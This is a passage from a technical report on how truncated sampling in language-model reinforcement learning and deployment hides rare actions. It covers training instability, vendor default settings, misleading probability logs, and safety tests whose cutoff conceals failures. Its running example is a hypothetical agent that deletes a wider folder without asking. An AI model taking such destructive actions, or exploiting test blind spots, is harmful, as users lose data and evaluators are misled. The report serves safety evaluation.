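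In the experiments so far, however, most of the measured damage came from a mismatch between the sampler and the training algorithm. The sampler excluded low-probability tokens, but the algorithm calculated its updates as if it hadn't. When researchers removed this mismatch, a model trained on truncated samples did about as well on mathematics as one trained on exact samples. Those experiments measured average accuracy and didn't track rare actions.

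### An action that is never drawn

Most of these experiments use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a checker gives each response a reward r. The advantage of a response is

A = r − (average reward of the group),

and some versions also divide this by the standard deviation of the rewards. The part of the system that updates the model, the learner, applies this advantage to every token in the response. If the sampler drew token y at a position where the model's probabilities are P, the learner pushes the logit of each token x by

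η · A · (1[x = y] − P(x)),

where η is a small step size and 1[x = y] is one for the drawn token and zero for all others. A positive advantage raises the drawn token and lowers the rest, and a negative advantage does the reverse. (A real network uses the same weights at every position, so the actual change also depends on what it learns elsewhere.)

Suppose the folder in the file-deletion example holds the only copy of something, and a response gets a reward of 1 for asking the user and 0 otherwise. With exact sampling, a group of eight responses has an 18 percent chance of including at least one that asks. If exactly one asks, subtracting the average reward of 0.125 gives it an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven an advantage of −0.125. The model becomes more likely to ask, and later groups include more responses that do. With top-p 0.95, no response asks, so every advantage is zero and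 the model learns nothing from this prompt. Increasing the group size helps only with exact sampling, as with repeated attempts at a task.

Importance weights are the usual remedy when samples come from a distribution other than the model's own. The learner multiplies the contribution of each sample by

P(y)/P′(y),

where P′(y) is the probability that the sampler gave it. This works for a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, the agent asks in about 0.26 percent of draws instead of 2.5 percent, so each question counts about 9.7 times. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. With top-p 0.95, each surviving action has a weight of 0.96, and no weight can help the question because the sample contains no questions to multiply.

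Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) state in *Stale but Stable* that the sampler must give some probability to every action the model could take. Truncation breaks this condition. They also rely on the condition to measure how far the model and the sampler differ. If it holds, half the average of |P/P′ − 1| over the samples equals the total probability on which the two distributions disagree. For top-p 0.95 in the example, that formula gives 0.02, but the true figure is 0.04. The formula counts only half of the difference because the removed actions never appear in the samples. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by training without truncation.

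### The sign law

Truncation can also distort what the learner does with the actions that remain. Wang and colleagues, who found that a cutoff leaves only one option at 60 percent of positions, worked out the distortion for a simple case. Suppose every response has the same advantage c, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one token to another. With exact sampling, the pushes on each logit cancel on average. With truncation, the average push on token x is

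η · c · (P′(x) − P(x)).

In the file-deletion example with top-p 0.95, the difference P′ − P is +0.037 for deleting, +0.003 for listing, −0.025 for asking, −0.010 for refusing and −0.005 for deleting the wider folder. A positive c therefore makes the agent more likely to delete and less likely to ask, whether or not asking would have helped, and a negative c does the opposite.

The sign law describes the effect on entropy. For small steps, the expected change is

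−η · c · δ, with δ = Σ P′(x)u(x) − Σ P(x)u(x) and u(x) = P(x)(log P(x) + h),

where h is the entropy. Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that δ is positive for top-k, top-p, min-p and any temperature below one, unless the sampler changes nothing or all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it is 0.013. A positive shift in the advantages therefore lowers the entropy, and a negative shift raises it. A temperature above one without truncation reverses both directions. The proof assumes that the sampler never favors a less probable token over a more probable one, so it doesn't cover locally typical sampling when that rule removes the favorite.

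A constant shift may seem unlikely, since the advantages in a group add up to zero. But many training programs add up the pushes over all tokens, which gives long responses more influence. The quantity that matters is the net advantage,

N = Σ LᵢAᵢ / Σ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the length of response i. If a correct response has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 3,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the net advantage is −0.25.

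In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, the sign of N depended on how training handled responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer. When these responses counted as failures, N averaged −0.08 and entropy rose. When they were left out of the update, N averaged +0.30 and entropy fell. With exact sampling, entropy barely moved in either case. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, entropy fell in the first case and rose in the second, as the law predicts. Agents also fail by running out of steps, so training on their rollouts without correcting for truncation sampling would probably tend to raise entropy too.

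A rise in entropy can accelerate because, as the learner pushes probability into the discarded tail, the growing tail makes each push stronger. The sampler never draws the discarded tokens, so training never penalizes them directly for bad results. Wang and colleagues solve a simplified case with top-k sampling, in which the discarded probability mass x grows at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x). In this case, x takes as long to grow from 3 to 6 percent as it does to grow from 6 to 50 percent. When the learner instead moves probability out of the tail, the change slows as the tail shrinks.

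### Training runs with and without a correction

The correction is to make the learner use the sampler's rescaled probabilities P′ instead of P. The push on each logit becomes

η · A · (1[x = y] − P′(x)),

and a constant advantage again cancels on average.

Wang, Steeves and Liu compared this correction with other approaches by training the 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Truncated runs used top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. The table shows the model's accuracy on problems it didn't train on, averaged over two or three runs. Before training, its accuracy was about 46 percent.

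| Sampling | Handling of the mismatch | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | None, overlong responses count as failures | 28% | 0 | – |
| Truncated | None, overlong responses left out | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Truncated | Net advantage set to zero | 56% | 23% | 22% |
| Truncated | Learner rescaled over the allowed set | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Exact | No mismatch, net advantage set to zero | 58% | 66% | 70% |

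The researchers stopped the runs in the first row when accuracy reached zero by step 50. The rescaled learner trained on samples from the same truncated sampler and finished about level with exact sampling, so the mismatch caused the collapse rather than the missing tokens. Setting the net advantage to zero only delayed the collapse, because failed responses tend to pass through positions where the model's predictions are less certain and the cutoff removes more. The learner then pushes hardest toward the tail at those positions.

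Leaving out overlong responses kept accuracy steady without any correction, but the model's entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 by step 100. For a choice between two tokens, that would be a change from probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.09 to about 0.987 and 0.013. Entropy also fell in the runs with exact sampling, but only to between 0.22 and 0.26. The larger drop means that the less likely options had lost most of their probability, and a developer who watched only accuracy would have had little warning of this.

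Importance weights removed only about 2 percent of the difference in entropy between the two ways of treating overlong responses. Under truncation, each allowed token's weight is the total probability of the allowed set. This averaged 0.99, so the weights shrank each token's update by about 1 percent and left its direction unchanged. Wang and colleagues also cite single runs by the developers of a training library, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Entropy ended at 3.63 with truncation and importance weights, and at 0.54 with a rescaled learner.

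A shorter test used a 9-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 20 steps with uncorrected truncation and scored 78.7 percent. After ten more steps, the score fell to 75.3 percent without correction but rose to 84.2 percent with a rescaled learner and 84.0 percent with exact sampling. Before rounding, rescaling gained 8.8 points over no correction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.1. On four public sets of mathematics problems, the averages were 56.4 percent without correction, 66.4 percent with rescaling and 66.6 percent with exact sampling. The researchers note that part of the gain may be recovery from the damage of the first 20 steps.

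These results are good evidence that a developer can train on truncated samples without losing much average accuracy, at least in short runs. They are weak evidence about rare solutions, because every version of the 9-billion-parameter model was tested with the truncated sampler, so the tests could not detect solutions that only exact sampling could produce.

### Replaying the mask

Large developers already use this correction. Later papers cite *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for it. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampler Replay* that DeepSeek's report calls it Keep Sampling Mask. The program that generates rollouts records the allowed set at every token. When the learner later processes the same text, it sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before softmax, which gives them zero probability and rescales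 the probabilities of the allowed tokens.

Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the method for MAI-Thinking-1, a model that it trained on mathematics, software engineering and tool use. Without the recorded mask, training could diverge within a few steps. The learner can't always reproduce the allowed set by recomputing it. When Wang, Steeves and Liu tried this, the token that the sampler had drawn fell outside the recomputed set at about 0.06 percent of positions, or two or three tokens in a 4,000-token response, because the sampler and the learner round numbers differently. At Microsoft, the model could also go through up to 40 updates between generating a response and training on it, and the updated model might allow different tokens.

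Microsoft AI found that a larger p improved exploration but required transferring larger versions of these masks, so it settled on 0.97. This choice can affect which actions an agent gets to practice. In the file-deletion example, deleting and listing have a combined probability of 0.96, so the agent can practice asking the question with top-p 0.97 but not with top-p 0.95.

If training doesn't replay the mask, a penalty for deleting slightly raises the logits of all the other actions, including discarded ones such as asking. Replaying the mask gives asking a P′ of zero, and the sampler never draws it, so its logit gets no gradient at that position.

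This exclusion isn't always permanent. Suppose training uses top-p 0.95, penalizes deleting and rewards listing. The logit for deleting falls and the logit for listing rises by the same amount, while the logit for asking stays unchanged. Once the probability of deleting has fallen from 0.88 to about 0.81, deleting and listing together no longer reach 0.95, so top-p includes asking again. When deleting and listing are equally likely, the agent asks in about 4.5 percent of draws, and asking can earn a reward. If listing becomes as dominant as deleting was, asking is excluded again. A rare action is therefore most likely to return while probability is split fairly evenly between the more likely actions.

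Truncation during training also leaves harmful actions uncorrected when the cutoff removes them. If the cutoff always removes the option to delete the wider folder, training never penalizes that action, so its logit stays the same as well. An agent that runs with the training cutoff will still avoid the deletion, but if a user loosens the cutoff, the agent can carry it out.

Aghajohari and colleagues argue that developers should train to improve the sampler's results, because people will eventually use the sampler and not the idealized model inside the learner. Their method replays the sampler's internal values as well as its choices. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, it solved 55.9 percent of test puzzles after 600 steps, compared with 45.6 percent for a method that corrects only the final probabilities. The higher-scoring version also gave less weight to tokens where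 the sampler and learner disagreed most. The mismatch in that experiment came from low-precision arithmetic, not truncation. The argument applies to an agent whose users keep the training settings, but less well to an open model, because anyone can change the sampler.

Other parts of the training process can exclude rare solutions even without a truncation cutoff. Microsoft AI first draws 16 responses to a problem and continues only if 5 to 80 percent of them succeed. It then brings the total to 128 and trains on the problem only if 10 to 80 percent succeed. A problem that the model solves with probability 0.03 has a 39 percent chance of producing a success among the first 16 responses. The second filter requires at least 13 successes in 128 responses, but such a problem averages about four. The developers discard these problems because the model learns little from groups of responses with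 nearly identical rewards. Removing the cutoff would make no difference for a solution this rare unless they also changed the filter.

Microsoft AI also found a direct benefit from truncation. As responses grew longer in training, the model began to mix foreign words into its English reasoning, which coincided with sudden increases in the mismatch between sampler and learner. The team used a reward that discouraged the mixing, but found that top-p was about as effective at preventing single, improbable foreign words, and removing those words from English sentences doesn't remove any useful actions.

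An older method, NLPO, restricts the vocabulary as part of the policy. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes how it keeps a second copy of the model and refreshes it only after a fixed number of steps. The current model can choose only tokens in the copy's top-p set, with the aim of masking irrelevant language. The delay adds another risk, because a question that the current model has just learned to favor stays unavailable until the next refresh if the older copy gives it a low probability.

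### Useful words that training penalties remove

Training can also eliminate a rare token that the sampler does draw. Huang and colleagues studied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which they call reasoning sparks. They found that these words often appeared at low probabilities before reinforcement learning and became much scarcer during it. They attribute the decline to excessive penalties. When a response fails, the training algorithm applies a negative advantage to every token in it, including a "wait" that had nothing to do with the failure.

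The update formula may explain why rare words are vulnerable. A negative advantage lowers the logit of the drawn token in proportion to 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the token's probability. This factor is 0.99 for a word with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for a word with probability 0.9, so the same failure lowers the rare word's logit about ten times as much. A success raises it just as much, but after a few early failures the sampler seldom draws the word, so it has few chances to recover.

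The obvious remedy is to reward entropy, which makes all unlikely tokens more common. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, this made accuracy collapse sooner than standard training did, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. Their own method, low-probability regularization, tries to protect only the useful ones. It first applies a min-p filter with a threshold of 0.02 and rescales what survives, which gives a filtered distribution q. It then adds a penalty of

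Σ q(x) log(q(x)/P(x))

to the training objective at certain positions. The penalty grows without limit as P(x) approaches zero for any token that passed the filter, which discourages the learner from eliminating that token.

The penalty applies to a sampled token only if its probability is among the lowest in the current batch (the lowest 1 percent for one model and 0.5 percent for another), it passed the min-p filter, and its response has a negative advantage. The learner treats all other tokens as usual, so rewards for good responses keep their full effect.

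With this method, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.17 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, 2.66 points more than with earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps. The method also changes the limits on the size of each update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of protecting low-probability tokens. Still, it is some of the most direct evidence that these tokens can be worth keeping in training.

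It is also evidence for filtering, since the method uses min-p to decide which tokens to protect. A wrong decision does less harm here than in sampling, because a token that fails the filter loses its protection but can still be sampled. In the file-deletion example, the filter could protect asking but not refusing, and it could also fail to protect a question with several possible openings. The filter also uses the model's recent probabilities, so a useful word that falls below the floor is treated as noise from then on.

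### A cutoff that changes during training

The strongest reported gains from truncation in training come from a rule that adjusts itself. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, by Ousmane Dia, builds on top-nσ but replaces that rule's fixed width n with

n = γ · h,

where h is the entropy at that position, and keeps n within set limits. An unsure model gets a wide allowed set and a confident one a narrow set. For each response, a controller chooses γ from ten values between 5 and 32, or chooses not to truncate at all.

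This rule is often much looser than top-nσ. The file-deletion choice has an entropy of 0.48, so n is 2.4 even with γ = 5. If the logits have the typical spread of 2.2, the floor is about 0.0045 and the rule keeps all five actions, whereas top-nσ with n = 1 keeps only deletion. The rule is stricter when the model is confident. At the earlier choice between branches with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, γ = 5 removes the rare branch, while γ = 32 keeps it.

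Dia trained a model with 33 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active for each token, and compared the adaptive rule with untruncated sampling. The table shows the difference in score for three limits on response length. AIME is a mathematics contest, IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and Codeforces is a programming contest with Elo ratings like those in chess.

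| Test | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +3.7 points | +4.0 points | +7.0 points |
| IFBench, strict | +1.9 points | +7.6 points | +10.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 0 | +1.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Codeforces | −59 Elo | +230 Elo | +212 Elo |
| Reported average, without Codeforces | +1.9 points | +3.8 points | +5.2 points |

The gains grow with the length limit, as expected if stray tokens have more chances to do harm in a long response. However, the reported averages are somewhat too high. The gains on the eight percentage scores the paper lists average 1.5, 3.1 and 4.5 points as the limit increases. Two of these scores are the strict and loose versions of IFBench, and without them the average gain at 32K is 2.4 points.

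The adaptive rule was active in both training and testing, so the comparison also combines its effect on what the model learned with its effect on test-time sampling. At 32K, the model with the adaptive rule was already far ahead on IFBench at the first recorded checkpoint. This early lead may come partly from cleaner sampling during the test.

On Codeforces with an 8K limit, the adaptive rule lost 59 Elo points even though the model wrote about 40 percent more tokens in its solutions. Dia concludes that the model didn't simply run out of room, and suggests that under a tight limit the rule made it harder for the model to produce correct, complete programs. The experiment doesn't show whether the cutoff removed a token needed for those programs.

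The option to stop truncating was essential. Without it, training began well, but the entropy, the size of the updates and other warning signs later rose too far. Dia gives no figures for this comparison and attributes the trouble to constant pressure from the cutoff. The mismatch that Wang, Steeves and Liu studied is another possible explanation. Their law predicts rising entropy when failed responses are longer than successful ones, and Dia describes no rescaling of the learner. If the mismatch was the cause, replaying the mask might have stabilized training without giving up truncation.

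The controller scores each truncation setting by the entropy that remains after the cut, rather than by task results. Removing the least probable tokens can never raise the entropy, so this score always favors looser settings, although the controller still tries strict ones because it picks partly at random. Dia notes that a task score could replace the entropy. An agent's controller could then learn to loosen the cutoff where a rare action improves the task score, but only if some of its looser runs had sampled that action.

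## Surveys of default settings and what safety tests can miss

An agent can run with a cutoff that its developer never chose. If the agent's code gives no sampling settings, the software that runs the model takes them from a file that comes with the model or uses its own defaults. Training software mostly leaves truncation off, while the recommended settings for open models often turn it on. When truncation is on, an ordinary log can show an action as possible even though the sampler could never draw it, and a safety test can find no failures because its cutoff removed them.

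### Cutoffs that come with the model

Modular makes software for running models. According to its documentation, the software uses the user's value for a sampling setting if there is one, then the value in the model's own settings, and then a general default. vLLM also loads the settings file from the model's folder unless the operator turns this off.

*generation_config.json*, the settings file of Z.ai's open model GLM-5, as reposted by a user called ASI233, sets the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95. A developer who serves GLM-5 through vLLM and sends a request without sampling settings therefore gets top-p 0.95. In the file-deletion example, this setting removes asking and refusing.

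Some files are much stricter. The one for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also reads images, set top-k to 1, so the model always chose its most probable token and raising the temperature had no effect. Earlier versions of vLLM ignored these files unless a program requested them, according to a comment in vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*. Upgrading vLLM could therefore change an agent's policy even if its code and model stayed the same.

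Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has different defaults. According to its documentation page *Generation*, the library uses greedy decoding unless the developer turns sampling on. With sampling on, top-k is 50 and top-p is 1.0, unless the model's file sets other values. In the file-deletion example, the agent would always delete immediately under greedy decoding, but could take any of the five actions under the default sampling settings.

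The same page suggests that min-p values from 0.01 to 0.2 are about as selective as top-p values from 0.99 to 0.8. This comparison is unreliable when an action can be worded in many ways. In the earlier example with twelve safe openings, top-p 0.95 kept seven of them, while min-p 0.05 kept none.

### What training software and recipes use

The paper that derives the sign law also surveys training practice. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues read but didn't run the source code of 19 trainers, which are programs that run reinforcement learning on language models. Thirteen set both temperature and top-p to 1 and apply no top-k, and another rejects any top-p below 1.

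The clearest exception is ROLL, which samples at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. In a choice between two actions, top-p 0.7 removes the second if the first has a probability of at least 0.7, so an agent in training would never practice the second action even if its probability were 0.3. Megatron-LM's trainer has no top-k setting. The server that generates its rollouts takes the value from the model's settings file, which sets top-k to 20 for the Qwen3 models, so a person who reads only the trainer's settings would not see that cutoff.

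Defaults also change over time. Some recipes for earlier releases of three training programs truncated with top-k 50, top-p 0.99 or min-p 0.1, but the current versions leave truncation off or no longer appear in the list. Different releases of the same trainer can therefore train a model on different actions.

Wang and colleagues also collected 123 technical reports and public recipes. They excluded 18 from their count because they had searched for those among programs with truncating defaults. The counts for the other 105 are below.

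| Sampler during training | Entries |
|---|---|
| No truncation, and the learner uses the same temperature | 46 |
| Truncation, with a corrected learner | 2 |
| Truncation, without a correction | 5 |
| A temperature that the learner doesn't apply | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

Of the 55 entries that disclose a sampler, seven (13 percent) trained with an uncorrected mismatch between sampler and learner, which can destabilize training. Five of these used truncation and two used a mismatched temperature. Truncation could have removed rare actions in seven entries, the same five plus two that corrected for the mismatch, because a correction doesn't bring back actions that the cutoff removed.

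Truncation settings are undisclosed for 50 of the 105 entries, so between 7 and 57 may have used truncation. Most reports on large models are among those 50. Wang and colleagues therefore apply their 13 percent figure only to public recipes, not to the private systems of large developers.

They also caution that the settings people usually quote for open models, such as top-p 0.95 with top-k 20, are for evaluation. A model may therefore practice an action in training that truncation removes in use. In the file-deletion example, suppose training shifts probability from immediate deletion to asking. Top-p 0.95 keeps the question only if its probability exceeds 3.5 percent. Raising that probability from 2.5 to 3.4 percent makes no difference to a user with that cutoff, but at 3.6 percent the agent can ask.

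### Opposite advice for agents

Developers of open models disagree about whether agents need a cutoff. According to vLLM's deployment guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek recommends top-p 0.95 for agents and 1.0 for other uses of the model, both at temperature 1.0. DeepSeek used its recommended agent settings when it tested the model on public coding-agent benchmarks, according to DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*.

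The advice is reversed for Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Unsloth's guide *Kimi K3* gives top-p 0.95 as the default and 1.0 for agents. NVIDIA likewise reports that Kimi K3 was tested with top-p 0.95 on single-step tasks and 1.0 on agentic ones. Existing experiments don't show which company is right. Roush and colleagues compared truncation rules on coding tasks at temperature 1 and found that none, including no truncation, differed significantly from top-p 0.9.

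In the forum post *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that two sections of the Qwen3.6 documentation gave different parameters. One section recommended temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for reasoning without a separate thinking phase.

The company that hosts a model may choose another setting. For the same release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a default temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95, while EmpirioLabs' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9. The table applies several of these settings to the file-deletion example, on the assumption that temperature comes before truncation.

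| Setting | Where it applies | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Transformers, with no settings | delete |
| Top-k 50 | Transformers, with sampling on | all five |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Kimi K3, for agents | all five |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, for agents | delete, list |
| Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | Qwen3.6, one recommendation | delete, list |
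| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on EmpirioLabs | delete |
| Temperature 0.95, top-p 0.7, top-k 50 | ROLL, during training | delete |

If EmpirioLabs applied temperature last instead, the agent would list the files about 3 percent of the time. Moving an agent from one host to the other, with the same model and prompt, could therefore reduce the chance that it lists the files before deleting anything from 8.3 percent to 3 percent or zero. A developer can prevent this by sending explicit settings with each request, if the service accepts them.

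EmpirioLabs lets users change both temperature and top-p. At least one service that offers Kimi K3 fixes temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95, so its users can't follow the advice for agents. If a service neither publishes its cutoff nor lets users change it, users can't tell whether an action is missing because of the model's own probabilities or because the sampler removed it.

### Logs that list forbidden actions

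A record of token probabilities can be misleading about what an agent might have done. vLLM can return the log probabilities of tokens with each response, but by default it calculates them from the model's raw output. According to vLLM's user guide, these values don't reflect the probabilities that the sampler finally used.

In the file-deletion example with top-p 0.95, the log would list asking first with a log probability of −3.69, which corresponds to the model's original 2.5 percent. A reviewer checking whether the agent could have asked first would see that 2.5 percent chance, even though truncation had reduced it to zero.

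If the agent really asked a question in 2.5 percent of draws, 200 draws would contain no question only 0.6 percent of the time. A reviewer who compared the logged probability with the number of questions would therefore suspect a cutoff. However, this comparison requires many draws at the same decision point, and an agent in use rarely reaches exactly the same context twice.

vLLM has another mode that returns probabilities after temperature and truncation. In this mode, asking would have a log-probability of minus infinity, and immediate deletion would have 91.7 percent instead of 88. This log shows that the sampler forbade the question, but not whether the model had given it 2.5 percent or one in a billion. A developer who is deciding whether to loosen a cutoff needs both versions.

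By default, vLLM also returns at most 20 alternatives for each token, a limit it takes from OpenAI's Chat Completions service. This is often enough to reconstruct the cutoff. At temperature one, if the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens add up to more than 0.95, those tokens include everything that top-p 0.95 allows. But an action that can begin with any of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, might not appear in the list, although the model would take it 10 percent of the time under exact sampling.

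An operator can remove the limit, but complete logs would be enormous. A run of 4,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 200 million values, and vLLM's documentation warns that the server may run out of memory. Most of those values would be useless, and a developer could record a few instead:

- the allowed set at each token, or at least its size
- the discarded mass
- the rank and original probability of the tokens that begin protected actions, such as asking, refusing and stopping
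- the combined probability of each protected action's openings before and after the cut

Recording the set of allowed tokens at each step takes little space when the cutoff is strict. With top-k 20, a run of 4,000 tokens has at most 80,000 allowed tokens, or about 320 kilobytes at four bytes each. Some training programs already save the set, which is also safer than recomputing it later because rounding differences can change which tokens are allowed.

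Both measures are needed because the discarded mass shows how much the cutoff could have mattered at a position, and the protected actions show whether it removed something worth keeping. A discarded mass of 0.04 might consist entirely of misspellings, while one of 0.001 might include the agent's only chance to stop. A protected action usually makes no sense inside the fixed format of a command, so a developer could record its rank only at decision points.

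Operators can collect these values inside the server with custom code for processing logits. vLLM no longer accepts such code with individual requests, but an operator can load it when the server starts. The same code could keep protected tokens in the allowed set, provided it acted at the right stage of sampling and not only on the raw logits. Even a complete record covers only the contexts that the agent reached. If a cutoff removed a word early in the plan, the record won't include what the agent would have done after that word.

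### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a tester runs an agent 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − f)^3000.

The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs falls to 5 percent when the failure rate f is about 0.001. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. This bound applies only to the mixture of tasks in the test. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 runs on each of 30 tasks, they show little about a 31st task. The bound also applies only to the sampler used in the test, which is easier to overlook.

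In the file-deletion example, the failure is deleting the wider folder, which has a probability of 0.005. A tester who uses top-p 0.95 will see no failures in 3,000 runs, or in any larger number. With exact sampling, the model would fail about 15 times in 3,000 runs, and the chance of seeing no failures would be roughly 3 in 10 million. If a user of an open model later turns truncation off, the failure rate becomes 0.5 percent, five times the 0.1 percent limit that the test appeared to establish.

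The test result is still correct for the agent with top-p 0.95. If the developer controls the sampler and keeps that cutoff, the cutoff is a legitimate part of what makes the agent safe. But it is a mistake to attribute the cutoff's effect to the model.

The same mistake can make a model look less cautious than it is. Over 3,000 runs with top-p 0.95, the agent never asks for confirmation, so a tester might conclude that it needs more training. Raising top-p to 0.99 would bring back both asking and refusing, and would still exclude the wider deletion. This fix depends on the order of the probabilities in the example, but the tester can find it only by looking at more than one cutoff.

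Moving in the other direction, from an exact test to a truncated agent, is somewhat safer. As with the wording of a protected question, truncation divides the probability of a surviving run by ∏ Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the probability that the cutoff keeps at step i. If the cutoff always keeps at least z, and a run has n steps, then

P′(failure) ≤ P(failure) / zⁿ.

For one decision with z = 0.95, a failure rate of 0.1 percent can rise to at most 0.105 percent. Over 14 such decisions it can at most double, to about 0.2 percent. No comparable limit exists when the test uses truncation and the agent doesn't, because a failure with zero probability in the test can have any probability up to the discarded mass when the agent runs.

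Long runs weaken this advantage. If a cutoff keeps 99 percent of the probability at each token, the limit is 1.3 percent after 256 tokens and exceeds 100 percent after 1,024. Real changes are probably much smaller, as they were in Khanbayov and Kurban's mathematics tests, but a tester would need new runs to show this for harmful actions.

A tester can also use runs from an exact test to estimate the failure rate under other cutoffs, without new runs. The tester discards every run that contains a token the cutoff would remove and weights each remaining run by 1/∏Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is the total probability of the tokens the cutoff keeps at step i. The weighted share of failures is the estimate. This works for short runs, but if the cutoff removes 1 percent of the probability at each token, only 7.6 percent of 256-token runs remain, or about 230 of 3,000. Almost no 4,000-token runs would remain. Truncated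 runs of any length can't be used to estimate the failure rate under exact sampling, because they contain no examples of the actions the cutoff removed.

Some published agent evaluations give enough detail to identify the sampler. The model card *GLM-5.3* reports temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 for ExploitBench, which allowed the agent up to 300 rounds of interaction. If a cutoff removed 1 percent of the probability at each of 300 decisions, 95 percent of runs sampled without it would include at least one choice it forbids, so the settings matter for interpreting the score. The sampling details for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also accompany tests of ability. To use such results as evidence about safety, a reader would also need to know whether people run the agent with the same settings.

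### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

A product may handle billions of requests, far more than any test. Jones and colleagues estimate the risk at that scale by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful behavior. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extend the trend from a small test. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the test, for behaviors that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

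Truncation can remove the data that such a forecast needs. Suppose a model takes a harmful action if it picks one of two possible tokens, and that token's highest probability across 1,000 test queries is 0.03. Under exact sampling, extending the trend might give a highest probability of 0.3 among a million queries. With top-p 0.95, every query in the small test has an elicitation probability of zero, so there is no trend to extend. But the harmful action would still be possible on the query at 0.3, because the cutoff removes the token only when its probability is 0.05 or less.

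A forecast from exact sampling would therefore give an earlier warning, even for an agent that will run with a cutoff. It would overestimate the risk from queries below 0.05, but those queries don't dominate the forecast. If the harmful behavior needs several tokens, the tester would have to check the cutoff at each one.

Another line of research estimates rare outputs for which sampling is impractical. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) sets out the problem as finding

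Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

where M(x) is the model's output and C marks the behavior of interest. With n samples, a tester can measure probabilities larger than about 1/n. Well below that, the samples almost always contain no example, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ looks the same as one of 10⁻²⁰.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. One approach it describes splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It finds inputs for which the model gives the target token increasingly high scores, then multiplies the probabilities of reaching each score level given that the input reached the one before. If each of eight levels has a probability of 0.1, the final probability is 10⁻⁸. A tester might use 1,000 samples per level, or 8,000 in all, whereas direct sampling would need about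 100 million inputs on average to find one example. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that accounts for both missed failures and false alarms.

In both papers the model always outputs its most probable token, so the randomness comes from the inputs, not the sampler. Their estimates treat an action with a 2.5 percent probability in one context as impossible in that context, as top-p 0.95 does. They describe an agent that uses greedy decoding and can miss a harmful action that ranks second on millions of inputs.

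Researchers could adapt the question to truncation, because *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* defines the problem for any yes-or-no property of the output. A tester could treat the model's whole allowed set as the output and measure how often it contains a given token, rather than how often that token ranks first. For the first token of a dangerous command, this would show how often the cutoff leaves that token available. For the end token or the name of a tool that asks the user, it would show how often the cutoff removes a cautious option. A method that climbs through score levels might also work here, since an input can come gradually closer to the threshold, but it would still cover only one token at a time.
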